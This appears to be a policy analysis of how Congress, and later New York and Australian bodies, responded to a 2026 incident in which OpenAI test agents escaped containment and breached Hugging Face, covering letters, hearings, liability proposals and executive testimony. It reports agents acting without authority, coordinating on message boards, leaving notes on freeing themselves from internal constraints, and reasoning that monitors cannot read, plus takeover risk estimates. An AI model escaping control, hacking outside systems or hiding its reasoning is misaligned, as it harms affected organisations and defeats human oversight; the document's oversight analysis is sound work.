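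The first formal bipartisan request came from Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee that had held the June hearing. They asked OpenAI for a briefing, instead of written answers, on how the models had got round its safeguards and why the company had not noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*. A briefing is quick and lets members follow up on vague replies, but it usually leaves the public with nothing to check. Ogles and Ramirez (2026) also said in the letter that they looked forward to working with industry on the limits of its guardrails.

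Other requests were more confrontational. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in August, and Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* urged Congress to open an investigation immediately.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an independent report the same day. Senators who wrote to OpenAI in September 2026 could quote the company's own account, whereas those who wrote in 2024 had worked mostly from newspaper articles.

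### Three senators write to Altman

| Sender | Request | Deadline | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (Republican), as subcommittee chair | Answers to 16 questions, and documents | 1 October | Statement to the press |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Answers to seven questions | 24 September | None known |
| Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information about OpenAI's models | Immediate | Statement to the press |

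Hawley wrote on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He opened the investigation as chair of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, which also covers the District of Columbia and the census. The subcommittee is an unusual place for an AI inquiry, but its remit covers emergencies like the one Hawley asked about, in which agents hack banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure.

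Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew their agents had gone rogue. It also reports his complaint that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report. Hawley sought internal communications, detailed technical information and the leadership's reasons for its decisions, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

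These were the right things to ask for. Recklessness normally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. OpenAI's timeline shows that some of its staff saw the warning signs in May, but the company says they misunderstood them. A published report can't settle who knew what, or whether anyone proposed stopping the tests and was overruled, but messages from the time might.

Hawley's letter also said his investigation would cover "growing allegations" of existential risk, and cited three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The broader scope probably won him more attention. But OpenAI's emails about a test in July can't show whether the 10% figure is right, and an inquiry into both the test and existential risk may examine neither well.

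In a narrower letter the same day, Senator Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authority, after an OpenAI employee told Time that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. Outside researchers had also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Blumenthal asked for a list of all such sites.

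His best questions were about the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that OpenAI had said in 2024 could delay a launch. He asked when OpenAI had told the committee about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of its recommendations. The answers would show whether the committee had done anything about the breaches.

In his letter, Blumenthal carelessly asked how OpenAI had failed to notice weeks of posts on public websites, then later said that OpenAI had apparently known about the German site by June. A company lawyer could answer the question by saying that OpenAI had noticed, which would sound reassuring. It would have been better to ask only for the date each employee or team found out.

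OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Hawley and Van Hollen with a single statement. It called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The statement did not address Hawley's complaint that the report left things out, or say whether federal agencies would get the access Van Hollen wanted. OpenAI does not seem to have published answers to any of the three senators.

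### The hearing of 30 September 2026

The hearing took place one day before Hawley's deadline. Similarly, he had held the 2025 chatbot hearing three days before Meta's documents were due. Members therefore questioned the witnesses without the answers and records that might have prompted new questions. Hawley could have set an earlier deadline or held the hearing later in October, although a later session would have been closer to the midterm elections.

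Senators had meanwhile been able to attend a private briefing on AI risk, planned for 16 September according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's page for the public session, *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the session's full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Five witnesses testified under oath, but Altman, whom Hawley had invited, was not among them.

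Chris Painter was the witness with the most direct knowledge of the breach, since METR had investigated it. He told the Senate that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He asked for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of the incidents they cause. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking Democrat, was similarly concerned that policymakers do not know how many incidents there have been, because companies may never publicly report many of them.

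Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies what it calls scheming. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, defines scheming as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals while hiding their real abilities and intentions. He argued that methods for controlling models were improving more slowly than the models themselves. When Anthropic asked Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

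Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how long before AI systems communicated in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable solution yet. A developer could train another model to translate, but he thought this "very brittle", presumably because people would have to trust the translator.

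METR and Redwood could work out what the agents were trying to do partly because the agents had written out their reasoning. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it acknowledged was harder to monitor. Blumenthal noted in his letter that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the investigation, had warned that the changes could make a similar investigation harder.

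At the time of the hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement in 2024, led the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI companies would succeed by the end of 2028 in training AI systems to carry out the whole process of AI research, including the parts beyond writing code. This is not a forecast of catastrophe or AGI, although he thinks that automating research in this way would be "a recipe for disaster".

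Kokotajlo argued that people would lose track of what was going on if a company automated its research. About a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face, and such a company could run groups hundreds of times larger. Today's staff are like managers of AI employees. In Kokotajlo's scenario, they would be more like the board of a company made up entirely of AI systems, and would rely on explanations written by those systems. Hobbhahn gave a similar timescale, saying that the leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years.

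Kokotajlo also said that the models in the Hugging Face incident had apparently had some training to behave well, and had earned reasonable-looking scores on tests of that behavior. If so, a law that only required developers to run such tests and publish the results would not have prevented the breach.

**Paul Ohm**, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed who should pay when agents cause damage. **Kurt Gaudette**, a senior vice-president at Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers, discussed utilities. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, not inventing new ways to attack them. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had directed an attacker towards the network that controls the physical equipment, then tried thousands of passwords. It failed because the utility had changed the default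 passwords.

Gaudette's case involved a human attacker, so it was closer to the misuse the House had discussed in June than to agents acting alone. But it was a useful corrective to the other testimony, because a basic precaution had stopped the attack and would work equally well against an autonomous agent. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks properly. He asked Congress to update the law on sharing threat information and to give operators a clear federal contact during an attack.

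### What the witnesses wanted Congress to require

Hobbhahn mainly proposed "embedded evaluations". Qualified outsiders would work inside an AI company with the same access as employees and test models throughout development, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also wanted companies to keep their models' reasoning readable and monitor their agents closely enough to stop bad behaviour.

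Embedding evaluators fits the Hugging Face case much better than testing before release does. An embedded evaluator might have seen the message board in May and understood it better than OpenAI's team did. The evaluator would also need the power to stop a test, or at least a duty to tell the government, since OpenAI's own staff saw the board and the testing resumed anyway.

Kokotajlo recommended that companies be required to disclose much more, including incident records and how they divide their computing power between making models more capable and keeping them under control. He also said they should use far less of their computing power to automate research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each devote about half of their compute to AI research and development, and suggested that 10% would slow the race considerably and leave the rest for products, safety work and lower prices.

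The second recommendation depends on the first. In 2024 senators could not find out how much compute OpenAI had given its Superalignment team, so a cap would mean little unless someone outside the company could check the figures. A company could also relabel capabilities research as product development. Kokotajlo offered a test that is harder to cheat on. If the companies really slow down, the trend in their progress towards automated research should bend downwards.

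### Whether developers should be strictly liable

Hawley spent much of the hearing on liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. He compared AI agents to other products and gave examples of an agent crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank.

In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) described Hawley as pushing for strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm that its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. But Roll Call reported that the bill Hawley had announced the day before would make developers liable for *reckless* design, and users for reckless deployment, which is a much weaker rule. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to pay Hugging Face whatever its staff had known, whereas under the bill OpenAI's misunderstanding of the warning signs in May might be a defence.

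Ohm favoured strict liability only where agents cause serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so his rule might not cover the case that prompted the hearing unless a court treated the company as critical infrastructure. For other attacks, he suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that people could sue developers and deployers for their losses. Hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is a problem when no person intended the break-in.

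He thought some existing law might apply, including state law on negligence and defective products and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive practices. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for no money, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Ohm told Liu that such cases would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better.

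The best argument for strict liability is that victims would not have to prove what a developer knew or that it was careless. Proving carelessness requires the developer's records. Even METR, which had OpenAI's cooperation, saw only some of its records, and an ordinary victim would start with none.

The case against strict liability got little attention at the hearing. A careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same damage, so developers would get less credit for precautions that failed. Companies would also have a new reason to keep quiet about incidents. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in, and a developer that expected a large bill might be slower to come forward than OpenAI was. Strict liability would therefore work much better with a duty to report incidents, which Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about.

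Liability of either kind also applies only after the harm, which is acceptable for a crashed website but not for the disasters Kokotajlo feared, which could be too large for any company to pay for. The Democrats on the panel emphasized mandatory standards and reviews more, since these apply before any harm occurs. Kim said that voluntary commitments were not enough. The day before, AI executives had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding".

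Hawley said that the companies asking for regulation wanted to write the rules themselves and to gain an exemption from antitrust law, and he rejected both. His suspicion is reasonable, but refusing any exemption has a drawback. In June, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum had told the House that fear of antitrust law kept the forum's members from discussing how to counter the copying of their models. A narrow exemption for sharing safety information, with government officials present, would be less open to abuse than the broad one Hawley had in mind.

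### Whether safeguards would hand China the lead

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed, saying "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", but she also wanted stronger safeguards. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

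Gallego thought this "whole China hypothesis" was implausible. He asked why the Chinese government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in an economy and society it controls so tightly.

At the House hearing in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken had only suspected that nobody in China was worrying about such things, and Gallego gave a good reason to think that its leaders would. But wanting control does not guarantee it, since OpenAI also wanted its agents to stay inside the test. A government that fears rogue agents might still build them because it believes it can contain them, especially in secret military programmes that its public rules do not cover.

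The two sides were also talking about different policies. Ernst objected to a pause, but of the measures the witnesses proposed, only Kokotajlo's cut in research computing was designed to slow development much. Incident reports, embedded evaluators and liability would take some of the companies' time and money, but it is hard to see how they would end the country's lead. Peters's dilemma is real for policies meant to slow development, but fairly mild for these other measures.

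Kokotajlo had an answer even on the first point, arguing that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would also slow it in China. This is plausible if Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American models, as several witnesses had told the House. The argument would weaken as China caught up, and the senators do not seem to have pressed him on how much of the American lead would remain.

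### Better evidence than in 2024, with large gaps

In September 2024, senators relied on what William Saunders and Helen Toner remembered of OpenAI and what they expected to happen. Two years later, the central claim was that OpenAI agents had breached Hugging Face. The claim included dates and counts, OpenAI accepted the main facts, and Hugging Face had reported the break-in separately.

The senators also had outside investigators for the first time. Painter described evidence that his organisation had examined, so the senators did not have to rely on his memory of a former employer.

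OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and gave the investigators six days of supervised access. Casar complained that they could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not have all of the models' output. He said they therefore could not examine the message boards that agents had used since May or a reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators used AI to help analyse the material and said they could not rule out errors. Blumenthal's letter, citing the New York Times, said the data covered a single week, possibly confusing the length of the visit with the period under study.

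Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several rogue groups of agents and that METR could investigate only one. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park and being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. METR listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. This is probably the most important question for lawmakers, because a single failure might call for better security at OpenAI, while a pattern would call for rules covering the whole industry.

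A day before the hearing, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. The hearing only began to do this. Its witnesses could explain what METR had seen and what might happen next, but none could say who at OpenAI had allowed the tests to resume, which only the company's staff and records could show.

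### What followed the hearing

OpenAI made its main changes before Hawley wrote, so his investigation did not cause them. In its August report, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, on its frontier models until it had improved security. It also promised to monitor the written reasoning of its models during advanced training and use. The breach and the publicity probably prompted these changes.

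On 1 October, the day OpenAI's answers were due, Axios reported that Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy planned to introduce their liability bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* had described the chance of an AI safety law before the November election as remote, and Congress does not seem to have passed one.

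The result of that election may matter more to the investigation. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to the law firm WilmerHale, so Hawley will lose the chair in January 2027. A Democratic successor will decide whether to keep pressing OpenAI for the documents. Ranking member Kim and Blumenthal, whose seven questions also seem to have no public answer, have reason to want them.

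## Getting company executives to testify

It is much harder to get executives to explain something that went wrong than to discuss a subject they like. Sam Altman was invited to Hawley's hearing on the Hugging Face breach but did not appear. In May 2025, he had spent about three hours before another Senate committee discussing how the government could help American AI companies beat China.

### Invitation, briefing, substitute or subpoena

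Inviting an executive to testify takes the least effort, but the executive can decline or agree to appear only if the hearing covers a comfortable subject. A chair who wants a famous witness has some reason to accept that condition.

A chair can instead negotiate a private briefing. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for one on how its audit committee reviews possible conflicts of interest among directors and officers, including Altman. It also requested the company's conflict-of-interest policies and related communications going back to 2015. Altman would have been a poor choice of witness because his interests were in question. The main drawback of a briefing is that the public learns nothing unless the committee publishes what it heard.

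Companies may also offer a more junior person, as Anthropic did when it sent Logan Graham in place of Dario Amodei. A specialist such as Graham is often the best witness on how something happened. But to learn why the company made a decision, or to get a binding commitment from it, a committee needs the chief executive or someone near that level, such as Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who testified in June 2025.

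A subpoena forces an executive to appear but doesn't guarantee useful answers. Issuing one can take votes and time, and a company that was cooperating may stop volunteering information. A witness who fears prosecution can also refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination.

### Altman before the Commerce Committee, May 2025

Ted Cruz called his hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the hearing would help find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". The witnesses were Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. Su described deep partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI, and Smith said the four companies depended on one another. The panel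 included no critics, so it was one-sided in the opposite direction from the insiders' hearing of September 2024.

Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America copied the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Tech Policy Press wrote in the summary published with its transcript that Altman was rejecting proposals for developers to vet their own systems before release. That claim is much broader than the one he agreed to, since Cruz had asked about government approval.

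Even so, Altman had changed his position. In May 2023 he had proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, especially the riskiest ones (Fortune, 2025). Requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model is a form of prior approval, whether or not it is heavy-handed.

One explanation is that Altman changed his mind. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but that as he learned more about how the world works he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He told another senator that European users often wait months for new OpenAI products because of Europe's approval process. He kept to the new position in June 2026, when he told Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring model approvals, according to *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026).

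The other explanation is that his audience had changed. In 2023 he was speaking to Blumenthal and Hawley, who went on to propose licensing. Two years later, Axios (2025) reported that the mood on Capitol Hill had "shifted dramatically in favor of scant, if any, regulation". Cruz told the witnesses that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. Even Schatz said he didn't think anyone on the Democratic side wanted European-style approval.

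Altman also seemed to adjust his answers to whoever was asking. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar that risk-based regulation made sense. Maria Cantwell, the ranking Democrat, asked whether the country needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." When Cantwell followed up in writing, he listed three useful things NIST could do, including developing ways to measure models' capabilities.

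Both explanations are probably partly right. His consistency in 2026 suggests that he really opposed approval by then, while the audience helps explain why he put it so strongly. There was also a commercial reason, because ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by May 2025 and delays to new models would have cost OpenAI more than in 2023. No senator read out the licensing proposal and asked Altman what he had learned since that made it a bad idea.

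Senators missed another opportunity with Smith. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked which independent teams reviewed Microsoft's AI assistants before release. Smith listed OpenAI's own process, the Deployment Safety Board that the two companies shared, a second board inside Microsoft, and teams that attack the product to find faults. He named no reviewer outside the two companies. No senator at the Commerce hearing raised the GPT-4 release in India that had bypassed the shared board, which Helen Toner had described to other senators eight months earlier.

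### The House Democrats' letters of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats sent three letters. Two went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed that its own models had hacked outside organisations in three incidents. In the third, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to work with committees to schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath.

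The 19 Democrats who signed that letter were in the minority, so they could not call the hearing or issue subpoenas themselves. Their right to add witnesses applies only once a chair has called a hearing. Stanciuc noted that Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. Johnson also favoured a light-touch framework. The House does not seem to have held the hearing.

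Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI. It contained 23 numbered questions with more than 30 lettered parts, and set a deadline of 24 August. Among other things, the members asked when the agent first reached the internet, whether OpenAI noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. They also asked how often in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to the government, the people affected or the public.

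One question concerned a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. According to the Office of Representative Casar, the members asked for a description of every such case, including what the model left behind and what OpenAI did about it.

Other questions in the letter were easy to dodge. The members asked OpenAI to commit to "the necessary guardrails to guarantee" that nothing similar would happen again. A company can agree to that without doing anything, because nobody has said which guardrails are necessary. The letter was also too long, with more than 50 questions and sub-questions. A company can look cooperative by answering the comfortable ones at length.

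Both companies replied with some information but did not release the logs (detailed records of what the models did) that the members had asked for. In his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September, but there is no public sign that either company released its logs. He would have done best to pick five questions and publish which ones each company had answered.

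### Altman's absence in September 2026

Altman does not seem to have explained publicly why he missed Hawley's hearing on 30 September, and there is no public sign that Hawley considered a subpoena. The legal obstacles were smaller than usual, since the chair of the full Homeland Security Committee does not need the ranking Democrat's consent. Time was a bigger obstacle, because Hawley had opened his investigation only three weeks earlier. A chair may also decide that an executive's absence is enough to make the point, though the committee then learns nothing from the executive about what happened in July.

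Australia's Senate also had this problem. That same week, Stan (2026) reported in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* that both chief executives would miss the Canberra inquiry, although Anthropic had asked for another date.

### New York's hearing and the limits of a substitute

On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of New York City's council met to consider ten AI bills. The council got further than Hawley in one respect, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each sent policy staff. SpaceXAI, another developer, did not attend despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court, according to *At NYC’s AI hearing, ex-lab insiders warn humanity may lose control* (Stan, 2026).

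The council also subpoenaed two former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Both testified. Jacob Coxon came voluntarily. A subpoena can protect a willing witness from a former employer, so subpoenas may have been more effective with the former researchers than with the companies.

Coxon said it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) also reported that the companies' staff could not put a number on the worst-case risk. That may have been the honest answer, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate this probability, and Coxon's and Turner's figures are personal judgements.

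Companies should be able to say whether they have tried to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Council members or senators could ask whether anyone at the company has made a written estimate, who received it, and what result would make the company stop training a model. Questions to Anthropic could begin with the public estimate by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of the chance of a catastrophe. If the policy staff cannot say whether the company accepts his estimate, the committee has a reason to call him to testify.

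Turner's testimony was more useful where he described events. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed the pages to two senior policy executives, and Google signed while the two were still reviewing them. A committee could ask all three for their accounts and request the emails.

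### Jensen Huang before the Senate Banking Committee

On 3 December 2026, senators finally questioned a chief executive under oath about something that had gone wrong. The witness was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used in AI. The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, asked him about smuggled chips, sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives.

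Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he also disclosed that President Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice-President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. This testimony is useful because a later witness can confirm or deny the phone calls, and investigators can now ask when Huang first learned of the smuggling and compare his answer with Nvidia's records.

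The hearing also showed that sworn testimony can leave facts in dispute. Some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about sales to China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators can make such an accusation in five minutes, but they need documents and other witnesses to prove it. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the Republican chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant records. It would have been better to have those records before Huang testified.

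Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, the equivalent of over 130 five-minute turns. That much time lets questioners return to an evasive answer, which they can rarely do in public.

The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that would apply if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. This approach lets a witness appear voluntarily but prevents indefinite stalling, so it is a better model for getting AI company executives to testify than the committee's handling of Huang. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, also wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board.

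This pressure was possible because the parties agreed. Scott said the committee was "of one mind" on national security, and Elizabeth Warren, the ranking Democrat, wanted to know why the government had let Huang sell to China at all. The parties have not agreed in this way on frontier AI safety, so a chair who subpoenaed Altman about it might have to rely on one party's votes.

### Questions that produced answers, and questions that produced speeches

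The examples below come from the Commerce hearing, the written questions that followed it and the August letters. Altman's written answers are in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

| Question | Who asked | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Do we need NIST to set standards, yes or no? | Cantwell | Three said yes, and Altman disagreed |
| How many engineers work on reducing energy use? | Ben Ray Luján, to Smith and Intrator | Neither knew, and Smith offered to find out |
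| How often did a model act outside its authorised boundary? | Casar and colleagues | Anthropic did not answer |
| What do you need from government, in five words? | Tim Sheehy | Slogans, such as "More electricians" |
| What about the singularity? | John Fetterman | Excitement, with "humility and some caution" |
| Should Congress ban superhuman persuasion by AI? | Roger Wicker, in writing | Praise for OpenAI's guardrails, and no yes or no |
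| Will OpenAI commit to regular public disclosures? | Schatz, in writing | A claim to "a long track record of transparency" |

The first three questions have definite answers, so anyone can see whether the witness gave one. Cantwell asked all four witnesses hers at once, which exposed a disagreement in seconds. Smith didn't give Luján a number, but he made a promise that the senator's staff could follow up on.

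Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, was the only one of 22 senators at the hearing to ask a serious question close to the subject of loss of control. Altman replied that some people use "singularity" or "takeoff" for the point when AI tools help create the next generation of tools. Fetterman thanked him and missed the chance to ask how much of that work OpenAI's models were already doing and whether any person checked it.

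Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, weakened a good question by introducing it with a paragraph about left-wing bias in AI. Altman answered the part about bias, saying that OpenAI designs its models not to have an agenda. Members can't interrupt a written answer, so each written question should stand alone, without a preamble.

Executives can avoid answering even a yes-or-no question. Schatz also asked whether OpenAI, after removing the cap on its investors' profits, still intended to support workers who lost their jobs to AI. Altman described the new corporate structure but did not answer the question. The written answers were most specific where the facts made the company look good. Cantwell learned, for example, that more than 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories had joined an event to try out OpenAI's models. A committee should expect to need documents to get less flattering information.

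### What the new majorities could do from January 2027

The Democrats who asked Johnson for a hearing will no longer need his permission. Their chairs could invite the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the same terms, which would avoid singling out the companies that disclosed the most. Warren said at the Huang hearing that she would fight for aggressive action on AI "in the coming Congress". She is the Banking Committee's senior Democrat and is well placed to become its chair.

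The committee could sensibly request the records first, then send a few precise questions, and schedule the hearing for several weeks after the answers are due. It could authorise a subpoena at the start, to take effect only if the executive declines. Hawley's questions to OpenAI and Casar's request for logs are already written, so neither investigation has to start over.

Democratic committees will find it hard to force executives to testify. Trump's Justice Department will still decide whether to prosecute an executive who defies them, and suing a company with good lawyers could take months. Public pressure and the companies' wish to influence any coming law may do more to bring executives in than the threat of prison, so the chairs have a reason to hold hearings while they are still writing the bills.

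## Choosing between public hearings, private briefings and a dedicated committee

Sam Altman missed Hawley's public hearing in September 2026, but two months earlier he had been due to meet privately with Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner had invited him and Jensen Huang to Washington in the week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plans but would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Neither Warner nor the companies seem to have published an account of what was said.

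A chief executive may well prefer a senator's office to a witness table, and a senator may learn more there. But the choice of forum also affects what Congress can do with the answers:

| What Congress wants | Public hearing | Private briefing | Dedicated committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Executives are guarded, though former staff may not be | More likely, but outsiders cannot check it | Depends on whether it meets in public |
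| A public record | A transcript, often of sworn testimony | Usually none | Yes, if it holds public hearings |
| Expertise | Hard to build in five-minute turns | A quick introduction for those who attend | Members and staff can build it over years |
| Power to write law | Only on subjects the committee already controls | None | Only if Congress grants it |

### Sanders's private briefing

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who was also preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, arranged a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. The Next Web named three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of AI's best-known critics; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for more caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The programme included nobody from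 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

Sanders does not seem to have published a list of the senators who attended or a summary of the discussion, so it is unclear how many Republicans were there. No bill or letter is publicly known to have resulted from the briefing. Hawley held his hearing two weeks later, but he had opened his investigation a week before the briefing.

Privacy probably mattered more to the senators than to the speakers. Tegmark had already given his views at a public panel that Sanders held at the Capitol in April, where Sanders complained that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that most of the audience that evening were congressional staff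 and progressive activists. In a private briefing, a senator can ask a basic question or admit to being frightened without an opponent using it in an advertisement.

### The case against closed sessions

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argue that Congress should work on AI in public. Their main example is the nine closed forums that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised for senators in 2023. Technology executives got extraordinary access, and neither reporters nor the public could assess their claims. The Senate never released a comprehensive record.

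Hickok and Rotenberg also complain that the report after these meetings focused on funding and mentioned data centres only once. Three years later, 56% of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Invitation-only meetings may exclude the people who know which issues are being overlooked. Bereaved parents helped the chatbot bill far more by testifying in public than they could have in a private meeting.

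The argument is weaker where Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the closed meetings for the failure of AI bills. They write that without public hearings, the press and the public understood little of the proposals. But Blumenthal and Hawley were holding public AI hearings at the same time, and their framework did not become law either. Public concern evidently doesn't guarantee a law. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

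### When privacy is worth it

Some information is dangerous to publish. If OpenAI's engineers had to explain at a televised hearing exactly how their agents got out of a test environment, they might help someone repeat it. Describing software flaws that nobody has fixed yet might also help someone exploit them.

Privacy can also make it easier for politicians to agree. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped lead the 2023 meetings, was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the senators disagreed, according to Fortune (2023). Senators negotiate most bills in private for this reason, including the AI safety bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described their talks while they were still drafting it. But agreeing is easier before anyone has to vote, and Schumer later accused Senate Republicans of walking away from negotiations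 on bipartisan AI bills.

Hickok and Rotenberg respond well to security concerns about public hearings. They point out that the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, held public hearings and kept an open record even though its subject was terrorism. Investigators can keep the details of an attack secret and still discuss the rest of the subject in public.

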